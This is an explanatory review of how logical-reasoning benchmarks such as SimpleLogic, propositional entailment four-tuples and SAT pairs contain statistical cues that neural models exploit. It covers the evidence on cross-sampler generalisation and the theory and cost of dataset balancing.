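Training BERT on a mixture of problems from both samplers did not make it robust to a further change in sampling. The model scored 95.6% on new problems of depth 6 from the same mixture. Zhang and colleagues then altered Label-Priority slightly, so that queries tended to have more alternative proofs, and accuracy at that depth fell to 55.2%.

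Later measurements help explain why patterns learned from one sampler can mislead a model on another. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) generated their own problems with both samplers and calculated how strongly various statistics correlate with provability. A positive correlation means that provable queries tend to have higher values of the statistic.

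| Statistic | Rule-Priority | Label-Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 0.277 | 0.416 |
| Number of facts | 0.123 | −0.171 |
| Rules per fact | −0.139 | 0.437 |
| Rules that conclude the query | 0.486 | 0.090 |

A model that learns from Rule-Priority problems to favour "true" when there are many facts will be wrong more often than right if it does the same on Label-Priority problems. The number of rules that conclude the query predicts the answer well on Rule-Priority problems but barely predicts it on Label-Priority problems.

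### Balancing the number of rules

The cross-tests show that the models depend on the sampler, but they don't identify a particular cue. To identify one, Zhang and colleagues removed the number of rules as a cue and retrained BERT. Extra rules can only add ways of proving a query, so queries are more often provable in problems with more rules. About half the queries were true in Rule-Priority problems with 38 rules, compared with 92.7% in those with 80 rules.

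They discarded problems until true and false queries were equally common at each number of rules. They also kept the dataset's original spread of rule counts and its size, so that the new training set would not be mostly small problems or give the model less to learn from. Because this requires generating many surplus problems, they stopped at 80 rules, which covers about 90% of the data. At depth 6, the percentages of correct answers were as follows.

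| Trained on | Rule-Priority | Balanced Rule-Priority | Label-Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | 95.5 | 88.3 | 57.3 |
| Balanced Rule-Priority | 97.0 | 94.4 | 68.1 |

The original model loses 7.2 points when the number of rules no longer predicts the label. Zhang and colleagues argue that only reliance on the number of rules can explain this drop, since the balanced problems were selected from the same source. This claim is slightly too strong, because selecting problems by label and rule count also changes anything else that varies with them. The balanced problems seem to be a little harder in general, as even the model trained on them scores 2.6 points lower on them than on ordinary Rule-Priority problems. This accounts for only part of the 7.2 points, so the original model was very probably using the number of rules or something closely tied to it.

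Balancing also raised accuracy on Label-Priority from 57.3% to 68.1%. The original model scored 38.2 points lower there than on its own sampler, so the 10.8-point gain closed a little over a quarter of the gap. The retrained model still scores 26.3 points lower on Label-Priority than on its own balanced test set. When Enström and colleagues repeated this step, the initial gap was larger and accuracy rose less, from 50.0% to 57.2%.

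The remaining gap probably has several causes. The number of rules is still a cue in problems with more than 80 rules, and the experiment did not change the other statistics. Vompa and Tammet point out another cue, which comes from the usual way of balancing depth. Researchers measure the depth of an unprovable problem by searching backwards from the query. Most of the unprovable Rule-Priority problems are shallow when measured forwards from the facts, so a long chain of derivable conclusions suggests that the query is true. Some of the gap may instead exist because BERT never learned to carry out six steps reliably.

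### Why full coverage is not enough

Even though both samplers can produce every SimpleLogic problem, enough data from either may not teach a model the general procedure. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) shows why with a simpler task, in which a model must learn whether one binary number is at least as large as another. The rule "strictly larger" gives the same answer unless the two numbers are equal, which happens about once in a trillion random pairs if both numbers have 40 binary digits. A model that learned this wrong rule would almost certainly get a perfect score on random test pairs, but it would get every equal pair wrong.

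Starting training from a correct solution may not help either. György and colleagues cite a result by Van den Broeck, one of the researchers behind SimpleLogic, who gave a transformer weights that solved a logical reasoning problem exactly and found that further training on examples could destroy that solution. György and colleagues attribute this to the standard training objective, which rewards confident predictions on the training examples and can favour weights that are wrong on rare inputs.

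The SimpleLogic results indicate that BERT did not learn to reason, if learning to reason means acquiring a procedure that works on every problem in the class. Its near-perfect score on problems from the sampler it was trained on was not evidence that it had. BERT still appears to have learned more than cues, because it would be very hard to score 96.0% on three-step proofs from an unfamiliar sampler by counting rules and facts.

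Zhang and colleagues also extend their conclusion to other neural models, which goes well beyond what they tested. BERT-base is a small model from 2018 that had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. Models that write out these steps have a different task, because at each step they only need to find a rule whose conditions are already met.

### Models that write out their steps

Three later studies trained models on Rule-Priority problems and tested them on Label-Priority. The table gives the percentage of correct answers over all depths up to 6. Comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons between studies, because the studies differ in problem size and mix of depths.

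| Study | What the model writes | Rule-Priority | Label-Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enström and colleagues, BERT | label only | 98.5 | 84.7 |
| Same study, BART | whole proof, then label | 84.5 | 75.2 |
| Same study, BART with a checker | one step at a time | 99.99 | 99.99 |
| György and colleagues | whole derivation, then label | 100 | 99.9 |
| Vompa and Tammet, basic model | label only | 87.9 | 56.8 |
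| Same study, basic model | whole derivation, then label | 95.4 | 81.1 |
| Same study, best variant | whole derivation, then label | 99.9 | 97.5 |

These models still show the gap when they give only a label. Writing out steps usually narrows it and sometimes almost removes it, but the effect depends heavily on how the model writes them.

Enström and colleagues used BART, a language model about the same size as BERT that can also generate text. When BART wrote whole proofs, it was less accurate than BERT even on problems from the sampler it was trained on, and it still did worse on Label-Priority. In the version with a checker, BART only had to name the next rule to apply. A conventional program then checked that the rule's conditions were met, added the conclusion to the list of facts and returned the updated problem to BART. Accuracy stayed above 99.8% for every combination of training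 and test sampler. BART rarely suggested invalid steps, so little of this accuracy came from the program rejecting them. Most of the remaining errors were copying mistakes, such as leaving out a condition or writing "courageous" for "fearless".

György and colleagues achieved nearly the same result without a separate program. Their ten-layer transformer rewrote the full list of known facts after each step, so it could read the current state of the proof from its own output. This may be why it did so much better than BART did with whole proofs, though the two models also differed in size and training. The test was easier than the original in some respects. Problems had at most 20 predicates and 40 rules, and the 99.9% is an average over depths. Randomly generated problems are mostly shallow, so a weakness at depth 6 might barely lower the average.

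Vompa and Tammet used problems of the original size, with equal numbers at each depth. Their basic model had only about two million parameters, and it still had a gap of 14 points when it wrote out steps. The best variant reduced the gap to 2.4 points. It could read the whole problem at once instead of strictly from left to right, had additional processing in each layer, and was trained on data that included pairs of nearly identical problems with opposite labels.

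The pairs are another test of whether cues cause the gap, because they almost eliminate the correlation between the number of rules and the label. Vompa and Tammet measured how the pairs affected label-only answers from models that had also learned to write derivations. With the number of training problems held constant, the pairs raised average accuracy on Label-Priority from 76.9% to 85.1%. This fits the earlier balancing result, but the average covers only three runs, and the scores without the pairs varied widely.

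Label-only answers also improved with more layers. With 128 layers instead of 8, they were about as accurate on Label-Priority as written derivations, as long as the problems were no deeper than those in training. These models had also learned from written derivations, so the result doesn't show that a deeper network trained on labels alone would close the gap.

The gap widens again on problems larger than those in training. With up to 60 predicates and depths of 7 to 12, the best step-by-step variant scored 78.5% on Rule-Priority and 61.9% on Label-Priority. Accuracy should fall somewhat on longer problems, but a model that had learned fully general forward chaining should not do so much worse with one sampler than with the other.

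Worked examples can also help models combine what they have learned. Yin and Wang (2025), in *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, trained small transformers on short pieces of longer chains of arithmetic, such as "B is A plus 1", and then asked for the whole chain. The models rarely produced it without help, but often did after seeing a worked example with the links in the right order. The task has no true-or-false label to guess, so it complements the SimpleLogic experiments.

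There is less evidence on larger language models. Vompa and Tammet gave problems from both samplers to Qwen 3, a model with 30 billion parameters, after showing it a single example. It scored above 90% on both when it reasoned step by step, but when it had to answer at once, it was close to guessing on Label-Priority problems of depth 2 or more. Qwen had not been trained on problems from either sampler, so it had little opportunity to learn their cues. To find out whether it would learn them, researchers would have to train a large model on one sampler and test it on the other, as Zhang and colleagues did with BERT.

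## Theory: why cues arise and what balancing costs

Random sampling doesn't guarantee a dataset without cues, partly because entailment is monotone. This means that adding a premise never destroys a proof, because everything the proof used is still there. Zhang and colleagues use this property to argue informally that problems with more rules should be provable more often in any dataset "not adversarially constructed". The argument becomes exact with one assumption about the sampler.

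### The effect of a single premise

Suppose a sampler independently decides whether to include each premise from a list of possible premises, for a fixed query. For a premise i, let A be the probability that the other included premises prove the query without i. Let D be the probability that they prove it only if i is added, in which case i is decisive. By monotonicity, adding i never stops the others from proving the query.

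When i is present, the query is provable with probability A + D. When i is absent, the probability is A. Because the choices are independent, the other premises have the same distribution in both cases, so

P(provable | i present) − P(provable | i absent) = (A + D) − A = D

A probability is never negative, so the presence of a premise never makes "provable" less likely, and makes it more likely if the premise is sometimes decisive.

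This is a standard result about functions with yes-or-no inputs. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell and Tan, 2012) presents it in terms of elections. A voter's influence is the probability that changing their vote would change the result. If an extra vote for a candidate can never make the candidate lose, each voter's influence equals the correlation between their vote and the result. *Influence as soft sparsity* (2026) restates the underlying fact for inputs that are present or absent.

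In the Rex problem, suppose each of the three premises is independently present half the time. "Rex is a fep" is provable only if all three are present, which is 1/8 of the time. The chance is 1/4 when "Rex is a dax" is present and zero when it is absent. The difference, 1/4, is the probability that the other two premises are both present, the only case in which "Rex is a dax" affects whether the conclusion is provable.

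Adding "Rex is a wug" to the list of possible premises creates a second, shorter proof and makes the effects unequal.

| Premise | Provable if present | Provable if absent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rex is a dax | 3/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Every dax is a wug | 3/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Rex is a wug | 1/2 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| Every wug is a fep | 5/8 | 0 | 5/8 |

Both proofs need "Every wug is a fep", so it is the strongest cue. A premise that no proof of the query uses, such as "Every wug is a blick", is never decisive and has a difference of zero.

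Making the two labels equally common doesn't remove the cues. If half the problems are provable and each premise appears in half the problems, an inequality in O'Donnell and Tan implies that the differences the premises make to the chance of "provable" add up to at least 1, or 100 percentage points. With 40 possible premises, at least one must therefore shift that chance by 2.5 percentage points or more.

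### From single premises to the number of rules

The SimpleLogic sampler Rule-Priority fixes the number of rules first rather than deciding on each rule separately. A similar argument still works if we hold the predicates and facts fixed. Drawing 41 random rules is equivalent to drawing 40 and then one more, and the extra rule can create a proof but can't remove one. The chance that a query is provable therefore can't fall as the number of rules rises.

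The length of the rules matters for a related reason. "If A, then D" applies in every situation where "If A and B, then D" applies, and in some others, so shorter rules make proofs more likely. Zhang and colleagues measure this with what they call the branching factor, the average number of predicates per statement:

branching factor = (number of facts + total length of the rules) / (number of facts + number of rules)

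A fact counts as one predicate, and a rule's length includes its conclusion. Two facts and three rules of length 3, 2 and 3 therefore have 10 predicates across 5 statements, an average of 2. In Rule-Priority problems, a query is less likely to be provable when this average is higher. Such a statistic would be hard to think of from looking at a few examples, and Zhang and colleagues argue that many others are even harder to think of.

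They also write that their intuition "assumes nothing about data distributions", which goes too far. By the same reasoning, more facts should make a query more likely to be provable, yet Vompa and Tammet found a negative correlation between number of facts and provability in the Label-Priority problems they generated. Label-Priority chooses facts to fit the labels, so the facts are not independent of the rest of the problem. Because the logic is monotonic, adding a fact to a given problem can't remove a proof, but problems with many facts may differ in other ways from problems with few.

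### When a missing proof counts as evidence

The derivation also fails if the absence of a proof can support a conclusion. Under the closed-world assumption, for example, adding the fact "Rex is a blick" turns the query "Rex is not a blick" from true to false. For a simple negated query like this one, the cue is reversed, since extra premises can change the query only from true to false.

Rules that depend on missing proofs can make the effects cancel completely:

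> If something is a dax and cannot be shown to be a blick, it is a zorp. If something is a blick and cannot be shown to be a dax, it is a zorp. Query: Rex is a zorp.

Suppose the facts "Rex is a dax" and "Rex is a blick" are each present half the time, and the query is true when exactly one is present. Adding "Rex is a dax" makes the query true if the other fact is missing and false if it is present. These cases are equally likely, so neither fact alone is a cue.

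### Parity and entailment without small cues

That example is a small case of parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones has an odd number of ones. If each digit is random, knowing all but one of them gives no information about the answer, because the remaining digit is equally likely to make the count odd or even.

Changing any digit in a parity problem always changes the answer, while most premises in a logic problem affect the label only in some cases. A single digit still doesn't help predict the answer, because changing it from 0 to 1 turns "even" into "odd" as often as it turns "odd" into "even". Under ordinary entailment, adding a premise can change the label in only one direction, so its effect isn't cancelled by changes in the other direction.

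A generator can still hide the cues by choosing the premises jointly. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, do this with a "cycle task". The rules form either two separate loops of n predicates each or one loop of 2n, and the query asks whether one predicate leads to another. With n = 3 and the query "Every dax is a blick", the two kinds of problem look like this:

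| Label | Rules, with → for "every ... is a ..." |
|---|---|
| not provable | dax → wug → fep → dax, and blick → zorp → lorp → blick |
| provable | dax → wug → fep → blick → zorp → lorp → dax |

Both problems have six rules, and each predicate appears once as a condition and once as a conclusion. When the predicates are assigned at random, any two rules have the same distribution in both classes. In general, a model must combine at least n rules to do better than chance.

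Cues of this kind seem to make a task much easier for a model to learn. When Abbe and colleagues drew 24 implications at random among 24 items, a transformer passed 80% accuracy after about 2,000 training steps. They give evidence that the model relied on how many links the queried items had. By contrast, a transformer with 10 million parameters failed to learn the cycle task within 100,000 steps once n reached 7.

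It has been conjectured that transformers trained from scratch can efficiently get above chance only if a small, fixed number of input tokens, together with the overall token counts, carries some information about the label. Training has been proved to fail on one variant of the cycle task, under technical assumptions. If the conjecture is right, removing every small cue from a training set can also remove what a model needs to start learning from labels alone.

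Written intermediate steps made the cycle task easy to learn, because each step depends on only a few tokens. But a model trained to write out paths of 6 steps failed on paths of 12, apparently because it had adapted to the number of steps in training. A version that based each new step only on the question and the latest step generalised to the longer paths. A model trained on a dataset with no small cues can therefore still learn a procedure that works only on problems of one length.

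### The cost of discarding examples

A simpler repair is to keep the generator and discard examples until a feature no longer predicts the label. Suppose that among problems with some feature value, such as 80 rules, a fraction p have the more common label. Of N such problems, N(1 − p) have the rarer label. Balancing means keeping all of these and an equal number of the others, which leaves 2N(1 − p). To end up with N problems again, the designer must draw more at the start, by a factor of

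k = 1 / (2(1 − p))

For Rule-Priority problems with 80 rules, p is 0.927, so only 339 of the 2,322 would remain and the factor is about 6.9. If the designer wants to keep the original spread of rule counts, this factor applies to the whole dataset, because the most unbalanced rule count determines how many problems the generator must produce.

Zhang and colleagues generated 5.6 million problems, ten times as many as they needed, to balance the labels for problems with up to 80 rules. This took 20 hours on a 40-core computer. They estimated that extending the balancing to 110 rules would require generating more than 100 times as many problems as they needed and would take more than 200 hours.

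Combining features raises the cost because together they predict the label better. Zhang and colleagues give three figures for Rule-Priority:

| Problems with | Share provable (p) | Factor (k) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 0.908 | 5.5 |
| 15 facts and a branching factor of 2.65 to 2.75 | 0.975 | 20.0 |
| the same, and 58 rules | 0.991 | 55.6 |

The formula gives 5.4 for the top row, and rounding p could account for the small difference. Zhang and colleagues describe the growth as roughly exponential and conclude that removing several features together is computationally infeasible. The table alone doesn't establish that, since at the speed they report, a factor of 55.6 would take about 111 hours, which is inconvenient but possible. The more serious difficulty is that each figure is a lower bound, because it covers only one combination of values. Other combinations may be more unbalanced, and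 a full repair would have to balance them all.

To make balancing easier, a designer could balance each feature separately, though combinations of features might still predict the label. Another option is to drop the most unbalanced combinations, which narrows the benchmark. When the benchmark is a fixed set of human-written items and no more can be drawn, balancing makes it smaller, as when Namjoo and colleagues pruned TruthfulQA.

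Discarding can't help when p is 1. In the four-premise version of the Rex problem, no query is provable without "Every wug is a fep", so there are no positive examples to balance the negatives that lack it. The designer has to create new kinds of problem, for example by constructing positives and negatives that match from the start.

### Competency problems

How much balancing is enough depends on which correlations count as faults. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take a strict view of tests of language understanding. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature, such as the presence of a word, carries any information about the label. With two labels, this means that

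P(label | feature) = 0.5

for every feature. "Amazing" does appear more often in positive film reviews, and a company that wants to sort reviews can reasonably use that fact. But the word can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence, so a model that relies on it alone hasn't shown that it understands the review. For Gardner and colleagues, a test of understanding should therefore remove the correlation.

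"Competency Problems" (Gardner et al., 2021) models biased data collection as rejection sampling. A person draws an example from a perfectly balanced source. If it contains a certain word and has the negative label, the person discards it with probability r and draws again. Among the kept examples with that word, the share with the positive label rises from 50% to 1/(2 − r), which is 52.6% when r = 0.1.

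Collecting more data in the same way leaves the share at 52.6% but makes the bias easier to detect. The test that Gardner and colleagues propose measures how far an observed share p̂ lies from the expected share p₀, given n occurrences of the feature:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

A share of 52.6% gives z = 0.5 for a word that occurs 100 times, which could easily be chance, and z = 5.3 for one that occurs 10,000 times. Unlike the PMI ranking that Gururangan and colleagues used, the test needs no separate adjustment for rare words.

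The test covered about 28,000 words in SNLI, with a strict correction for testing so many at once, and flagged far more of them than the PMI analysis had suggested. They included very ordinary words such as "for" and "to", which had the highest scores for the neutral label, and "there", which had the highest for entailment.

These weaker correlations also seem to affect models. Gardner and colleagues fed single-word inputs to a model trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z-scores to the 50 with the lowest. The model assigned the label a probability 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points higher for the high-scoring words. The researchers acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect could differ in full sentences.

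Gardner and colleagues trace such correlations to biased collection, but logic problems can have them even when the sampler is perfectly fair. By the inequality above, a set of problems with independently chosen premises and equally common labels always has at least one informative premise, so it can't be a competency problem.

### Too little balancing and too much

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object that removing correlations with single words doesn't go far enough, and that going further eventually removes what a model should learn. Their example is a training set of four reviews:

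| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the four pairs of words. If it has learned that "very good" means positive, it will misjudge "not very good". Preventing this would mean balancing pairs of words as well, and then longer combinations.

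But the label in this table depends entirely on how the two words combine. If each pair appeared equally often with both labels, the pairs would carry no signal either. Schwartz and Stanovsky conclude that balancing every combination of words, up to the length of the longest text, leaves nothing to learn. They leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing could remove all the spurious correlations and still keep a useful signal.

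Balancing every feature of a logic problem is impossible, because the complete text determines the label. It is also undesirable, because some features should predict the label. The three premises about Rex, for example, together predict "provable" perfectly because they are the proof. A designer has to balance only the statistics that a model could use without following a proof.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that some correlations are worth learning. People assume that someone who receives a gift is happy unless they hear otherwise, and a model that had unlearned such defaults would understand language less well. This is a good reason not to balance everything in ordinary text, but it hardly applies to problems about invented things such as daxes and wugs, where the designer has deliberately excluded background knowledge.

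They accept that balancing can remove some spurious correlations and improve generalisation. Gardner and colleagues found some support for this in SNLI. Other researchers had selected a subset of its examples that were ambiguous to a model during training, and had found that this subset produced better generalisation. It contained far fewer single-word correlations than a random sample of the same size. The SimpleLogic balancing experiment also offers some support.

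### Informativeness and invariance

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) questions whether correlation should be the standard at all. A feature is informative if it helps predict the label across a dataset. The label is invariant to a feature if changing only that feature leaves the label unchanged. Knowing whether one property holds does not tell us whether the other does.

Eisenstein illustrates this with restaurant reviews. If reviewers happen to like pizza, the word "pizza" predicts a positive review, but replacing it with "sushi" in "the pizza was delicious" doesn't change the sentiment. The word is informative but the label is invariant to it, so the correlation is worth removing. If "not" is equally common in positive and negative reviews, it is uninformative by itself, yet adding it to a sentence can reverse the sentiment.

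In this example, the negations and the adjectives are both uninformative only if exactly half of the positive reviews take a form like "the pizza wasn't disappointing" and exactly half of the negative ones take a form like "the pizza wasn't great". A larger grammar adds more such conditions, so Eisenstein expects datasets that meet all of them to be vanishingly rare. Because almost every feature will be correlated with the label, identifying the harmful correlations requires knowledge of the task.

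Logic benchmarks have an advantage here, because a solver can check whether a change to a problem alters its label. Renaming "dax" throughout the Rex problem or adding "Every wug is a blick" leaves the label the same, but deleting "Every wug is a fep" changes it. The number of rules is harder to classify, because it changes only when a rule is added or removed, and the effect on the label depends on which rule that is. Adding an irrelevant rule leaves the label the same, while adding the missing step of a proof changes it.

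*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) makes a similar distinction with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that a label would change if a feature were removed. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label. In the three-premise Rex problem, "Rex is a dax" has a necessity of 1 for "provable", because every proof needs it. Its sufficiency is 1/4, the chance that the other two premises are present. Both probabilities are 0 for an irrelevant rule.

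Joshi and colleagues then tested whether balancing works equally well for both types of feature. They added "!!" to some MultiNLI examples as an irrelevant feature and used word overlap between premise and hypothesis as a necessary one. For each feature, they trained RoBERTa on one group of examples, with the labels balanced, and tested it on the other. Accuracy was similar with and without the punctuation. But a model trained on examples with high overlap did poorly on those with low overlap, especially when the correct label was entailment, even though overlap had not predicted the label in training.

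They suggest that high-overlap and low-overlap examples call for different knowledge. A high-overlap example may depend on "whole" and "entire" meaning the same thing, while a low-overlap example may depend on northern Canada being cold. On this account, balancing helps with necessary features mainly because the model trains on more examples of rare combinations.

Removing the feature from the model's internal representation is a poor alternative. When Joshi and colleagues removed the word-overlap feature, accuracy on the affected examples fell sharply, whereas removing the punctuation feature did little harm. Similarly, a model that could no longer detect whether "Rex is a dax" was among the premises would be unable to determine whether the proof was complete.

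## Matched positive and negative examples

Discarding problems balances only the features that the designer has measured, and each added feature means discarding more problems. Another approach is to build positive and negative examples together from the same parts. If every query appears once in a positive and once in a negative, then no feature of the query alone can favour either label, including features that nobody has thought of.

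### Two premises and two queries

Evans, Saxton and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Networks Understand Logical Entailment?*, applied this idea to propositional logic, where letters such as p and q stand for whole statements and ¬, ∧ and ∨ mean "not", "and" and "or". Each problem has one formula A as its premise and one formula B as its query. Their generator looks for four formulas that meet four conditions, where ⊨ means "entails" and ⊭ means "does not entail":

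- A₁ ⊨ B₁
- A₂ ⊨ B₂
- A₁ ⊭ B₂
- A₂ ⊭ B₁

Each such four-tuple gives two positive and two negative examples, and each formula appears in one positive and one negative example. In Evans and colleagues' example, which can be checked with a truth table, A₁ is p, B₁ is p ∨ q, A₂ is ¬p ∧ ¬q, and B₂ is ¬q.

| p | q | A₁: p | B₁: p ∨ q | A₂: ¬p ∧ ¬q | B₂: ¬q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | false | false |
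| true | false | true | true | false | true |
| false | true | false | true | false | false |
| false | false | false | false | true | true |

A premise entails a query if no row makes the premise true and the query false. A₁ and B₁ are both true in the top two rows. A₂ is true only in the bottom row, where B₂ is also true. The top row makes A₁ true and B₂ false, and the bottom row makes A₂ true and B₁ false, so all four conditions hold.

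Now take a model that receives only the query. It has to give the same answer to "does A₁ entail B₁?" and "does A₂ entail B₁?", because it can't tell them apart. The correct answers are yes and no, so it gets exactly one right. The same goes for the two problems with B₂, which makes two out of four. Swapping the roles of A and B gives the same result for a model that receives only the premise. A one-sided model therefore scores exactly 50% on any collection of complete four-tuples, however powerful it is and even if it has memorised the answers. (If it answers at random, it scores 50% on average.)

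Evans and colleagues removed test formulas that matched a training formula once the letters were renamed. The proof applies only to complete four-tuples, so a filter like this must drop all four problems if it drops any of them.

### Searching with a solver

To find four-tuples, the program needs a quick test of entailment. A entails B exactly when A ∧ ¬B is unsatisfiable, meaning that no assignment of true and false to the letters makes it true. For A₁ and B₁ this formula is p ∧ ¬(p ∨ q), which could be true only if p were both true and false, so A₁ entails B₁. For A₁ and B₂ it is p ∧ ¬¬q, which is true when p and q are both true, so the entailment fails. Evans and colleagues ran this test with MiniSat, a standard satisfiability solver.

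The program first collects pairs in which A entails B. It then searches for two pairs in which neither A entails the other pair's B, and combines them into a four-tuple. According to the notes with the published code, Google DeepMind's *Entailments for Propositional Logic*, 200 pairs might yield 25 four-tuples, which leaves 150 pairs unused, though the ratio varies with the complexity of the formulas.

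Evans and colleagues compared the result with that of a simpler generator, which alternates between drawing entailing and non-entailing pairs. The table gives averages over 50,000 problems from each.

| Statistic | Simple, positive | Simple, negative | Four-tuples, positive | Four-tuples, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assignments that make A true | 3.7 | 10.3 | 3.86 | 3.86 |
| Assignments that make B true | 22.1 | 11.7 | 14.42 | 14.42 |
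| Share of premises with "and" as main connective | 35% | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| Letters in B that are missing from A | 0.80 | 1.39 | 1.25 | 1.60 |

The simple generator balances the labels, but large differences remain between positive and negative examples, because a premise that is true in few situations entails more and so appears more often in positive examples. Four-tuples make every statistic computed from A alone or B alone identical for the two labels. The statistic in the bottom row compares A with B, and four-tuples reduce the difference there but don't eliminate it.

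### Cues that compare the two sides

Evans and colleagues tested for leftover cues by training two "bag-of-words" models, which average the symbols in each formula and ignore their order, so they can't distinguish "p implies q" from "q implies p". The better model scored 57.1% on the easy test set, where formulas have 1 to 10 connectives, and 51.0% on the hard one, where they have 15 to 20. So some cues remain, at least in short formulas.

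A four-tuple about Rex shows how they can.

| Premises | Rex is a wug | Rex is a blick |
|---|---|---|
| Rex is a dax. Every dax is a wug. | follows | does not follow |
| Rex is a fep. Every fep is a blick. | does not follow | follows |

A one-sided model scores 50% here, as the proof shows it must. But a model that checks whether the query's last word appears in the premises gets all four right.

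Something similar happens in the propositional data, and the four conditions make it worse. They rule out a premise that is always false, which would entail everything, and a query that is always true, which everything would entail. So if a premise A and a query B have no letters in common, some assignment makes A true and some assignment makes B false. Since the two assignments involve different letters, we can combine them into one that makes A true and B false, which shows that A doesn't entail B. In a complete four-tuple, "no shared letters" therefore always means "not entailed". This is a valid inference, but a model can make it without working out what either formula means.

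The two bag-of-words models also differ in an informative way. The linear one adds a score for A to a score for B, and it reached only 51.4% on the easy test. In any four-tuple, additive scores satisfy

score(A₁, B₁) + score(A₂, B₂) = score(A₁, B₂) + score(A₂, B₁)

because each side contains the same four parts. The positives can't all score above the threshold while the negatives all score below it, so this model gets at most three of the four right. The model that reached 57.1% passes both averages through a small neural network, which can respond to combinations such as the same letter on both sides.

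The published data include three yes-or-no comparisons for each problem: whether the premise A is at least as long as the query B, whether all of B's letters occur in A, and whether they occur there with the same signs (negated or not) once both formulas are rewritten so that "not" applies only to single letters. Even a comparison of lengths can reveal information about the label. If A₁, B₁, A₂ and B₂ have 5, 4, 2 and 1 symbols, the premise is longer than the query in both positives (A₁ with B₁ and A₂ with B₂) but in only one of the negatives (A₁ with B₂).

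A designer can remove many such cues by making the premises share their vocabulary as well. In the Rex example, both sets of premises could contain both rules and differ only in whether the fact is "Rex is a dax" or "Rex is a fep". Every query word then occurs once in each set, and to answer, a model has to follow a link from the fact.

Because some cues survive, other models should be compared with the bag of words. A transformer scored 56.8% on the easy test, slightly less than the bag of words, so its score is no evidence of logical ability. The best model in the study, PossibleWorldNet, evaluates both formulas in many randomly generated "worlds" and scored 98.6%. *Directed Graph Networks for Logical Entailment* (Rawson and Reger, 2020) later reported 99.3% with a network that reads formulas as graphs. Symbol counts can't account for scores this high, but the bag-of-words result doesn't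 show how well subtler comparisons could do.

### Satisfiable and unsatisfiable pairs

Another way to match examples is to change as little as possible between a positive and its negative. *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (Selsam, Lamm and colleagues, 2018) did this for the satisfiability problem, in which a model judges whether any assignment makes a formula true. Each formula is a list of clauses, such as (x ∨ ¬y), and an assignment must make every clause true. Terms such as x and ¬y are called literals.

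The generator adds random clauses one at a time and calls MiniSat after each, until the formula becomes unsatisfiable. It then negates one literal in the last clause to get a satisfiable partner. For example:

- unsatisfiable: (x ∨ y), (x ∨ ¬y), (¬x ∨ z), (¬x ∨ ¬z)
- satisfiable: (x ∨ y), (x ∨ ¬y), (¬x ∨ z), (x ∨ ¬z)

The first three clauses force x and z to be true, which makes ¬x ∨ ¬z false. Changing ¬x to x repairs the clause. This kind of repair works whenever a formula is satisfiable until its last clause is added. Any assignment that satisfies the earlier clauses must make every literal in the last clause false, since the full formula is unsatisfiable. Negating any one of those literals therefore makes the clause true under that assignment.

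The two formulas in a pair have the same number of clauses, the same clause lengths and the same variables in the same places. With 40 variables, each formula has almost 200 clauses and about a thousand literals, and the two differ in one literal. Selsam and colleagues could not get an LSTM, an older type of network for sequences, above 50% accuracy even on its training set.

NeuroSAT, a graph-based network built by Selsam and colleagues, classified 85% of the formulas correctly, including 96% of the unsatisfiable ones and 73% of the satisfiable ones. Selsam and colleagues could also read a correct satisfying assignment out of its internal state for 70% of the satisfiable formulas, although the training data contained only labels. When they encoded graph problems such as colouring as formulas, they recovered solutions to 85% of the 4,888 satisfiable ones. These solutions are more convincing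 than the classification scores, because a shortcut would not produce them. The high score on unsatisfiable formulas is less convincing, because NeuroSAT predicts "unsatisfiable" by default until it finds a solution.

Later researchers have adopted these pairs partly because they resist shortcuts. *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* (2025) gives this reason for training on 25,000 of them, and *Understanding GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability through Approximation Algorithms* (2024) states that the generator ensures "no superficial features exist". The construction doesn't guarantee this, because it equalises everything except the signs of the literals, and the signs probably still give a slight indication of whether a formula is satisfiable. A literal that occurs often in the earlier clauses tends to be true in their solutions, while every literal in the last clause of an unsatisfiable formula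 is false in all of those solutions. In the small example, x is positive in three of its four occurrences in the satisfiable formula and in two of four in the unsatisfiable one.

NeuroSAT's search also appears fragile. *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) retrained it on the same kind of pairs, then altered satisfiable formulas to mislead it. It almost never reached the right answer on the altered formulas. The paper suggests that the training problems were too easy or contained spurious features, but doesn't rule out that the network lacks the capacity.

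### When the edit becomes the cue

Pairs that differ in only one literal can still contain a shortcut if the edit always follows the same pattern. Selsam and colleagues showed this with a second dataset, made to teach the network to detect contradictions. Every unsatisfiable formula contained one of three fixed contradictory groups of three to nine clauses, and its satisfiable partner contained the same group with one literal negated. The network scored 100%, apparently by recognising the three groups. Selsam and colleagues write that it may simply have memorised them, and they didn't expect it to recognise others. Both datasets consist of pairs that differ in one literal, so the size of the edit can't explain why the network learned a search procedure from one and pattern matching from the other.

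*Toward Mechanistic Explanation of Deductive Reasoning in Language Models* (Maltoni and Ferrara, 2025) makes the same point with chains of rules. Each problem has five rules such as A → B ("if A, then B") and asks whether a further rule follows. In an early design, which Maltoni and Ferrara later changed, every positive was an unbroken chain of five rules, and negatives had an extra letter that broke the chain. A small transformer learned the task from labels alone, but they found that it was counting the distinct letters in the problem, since negatives had one more.

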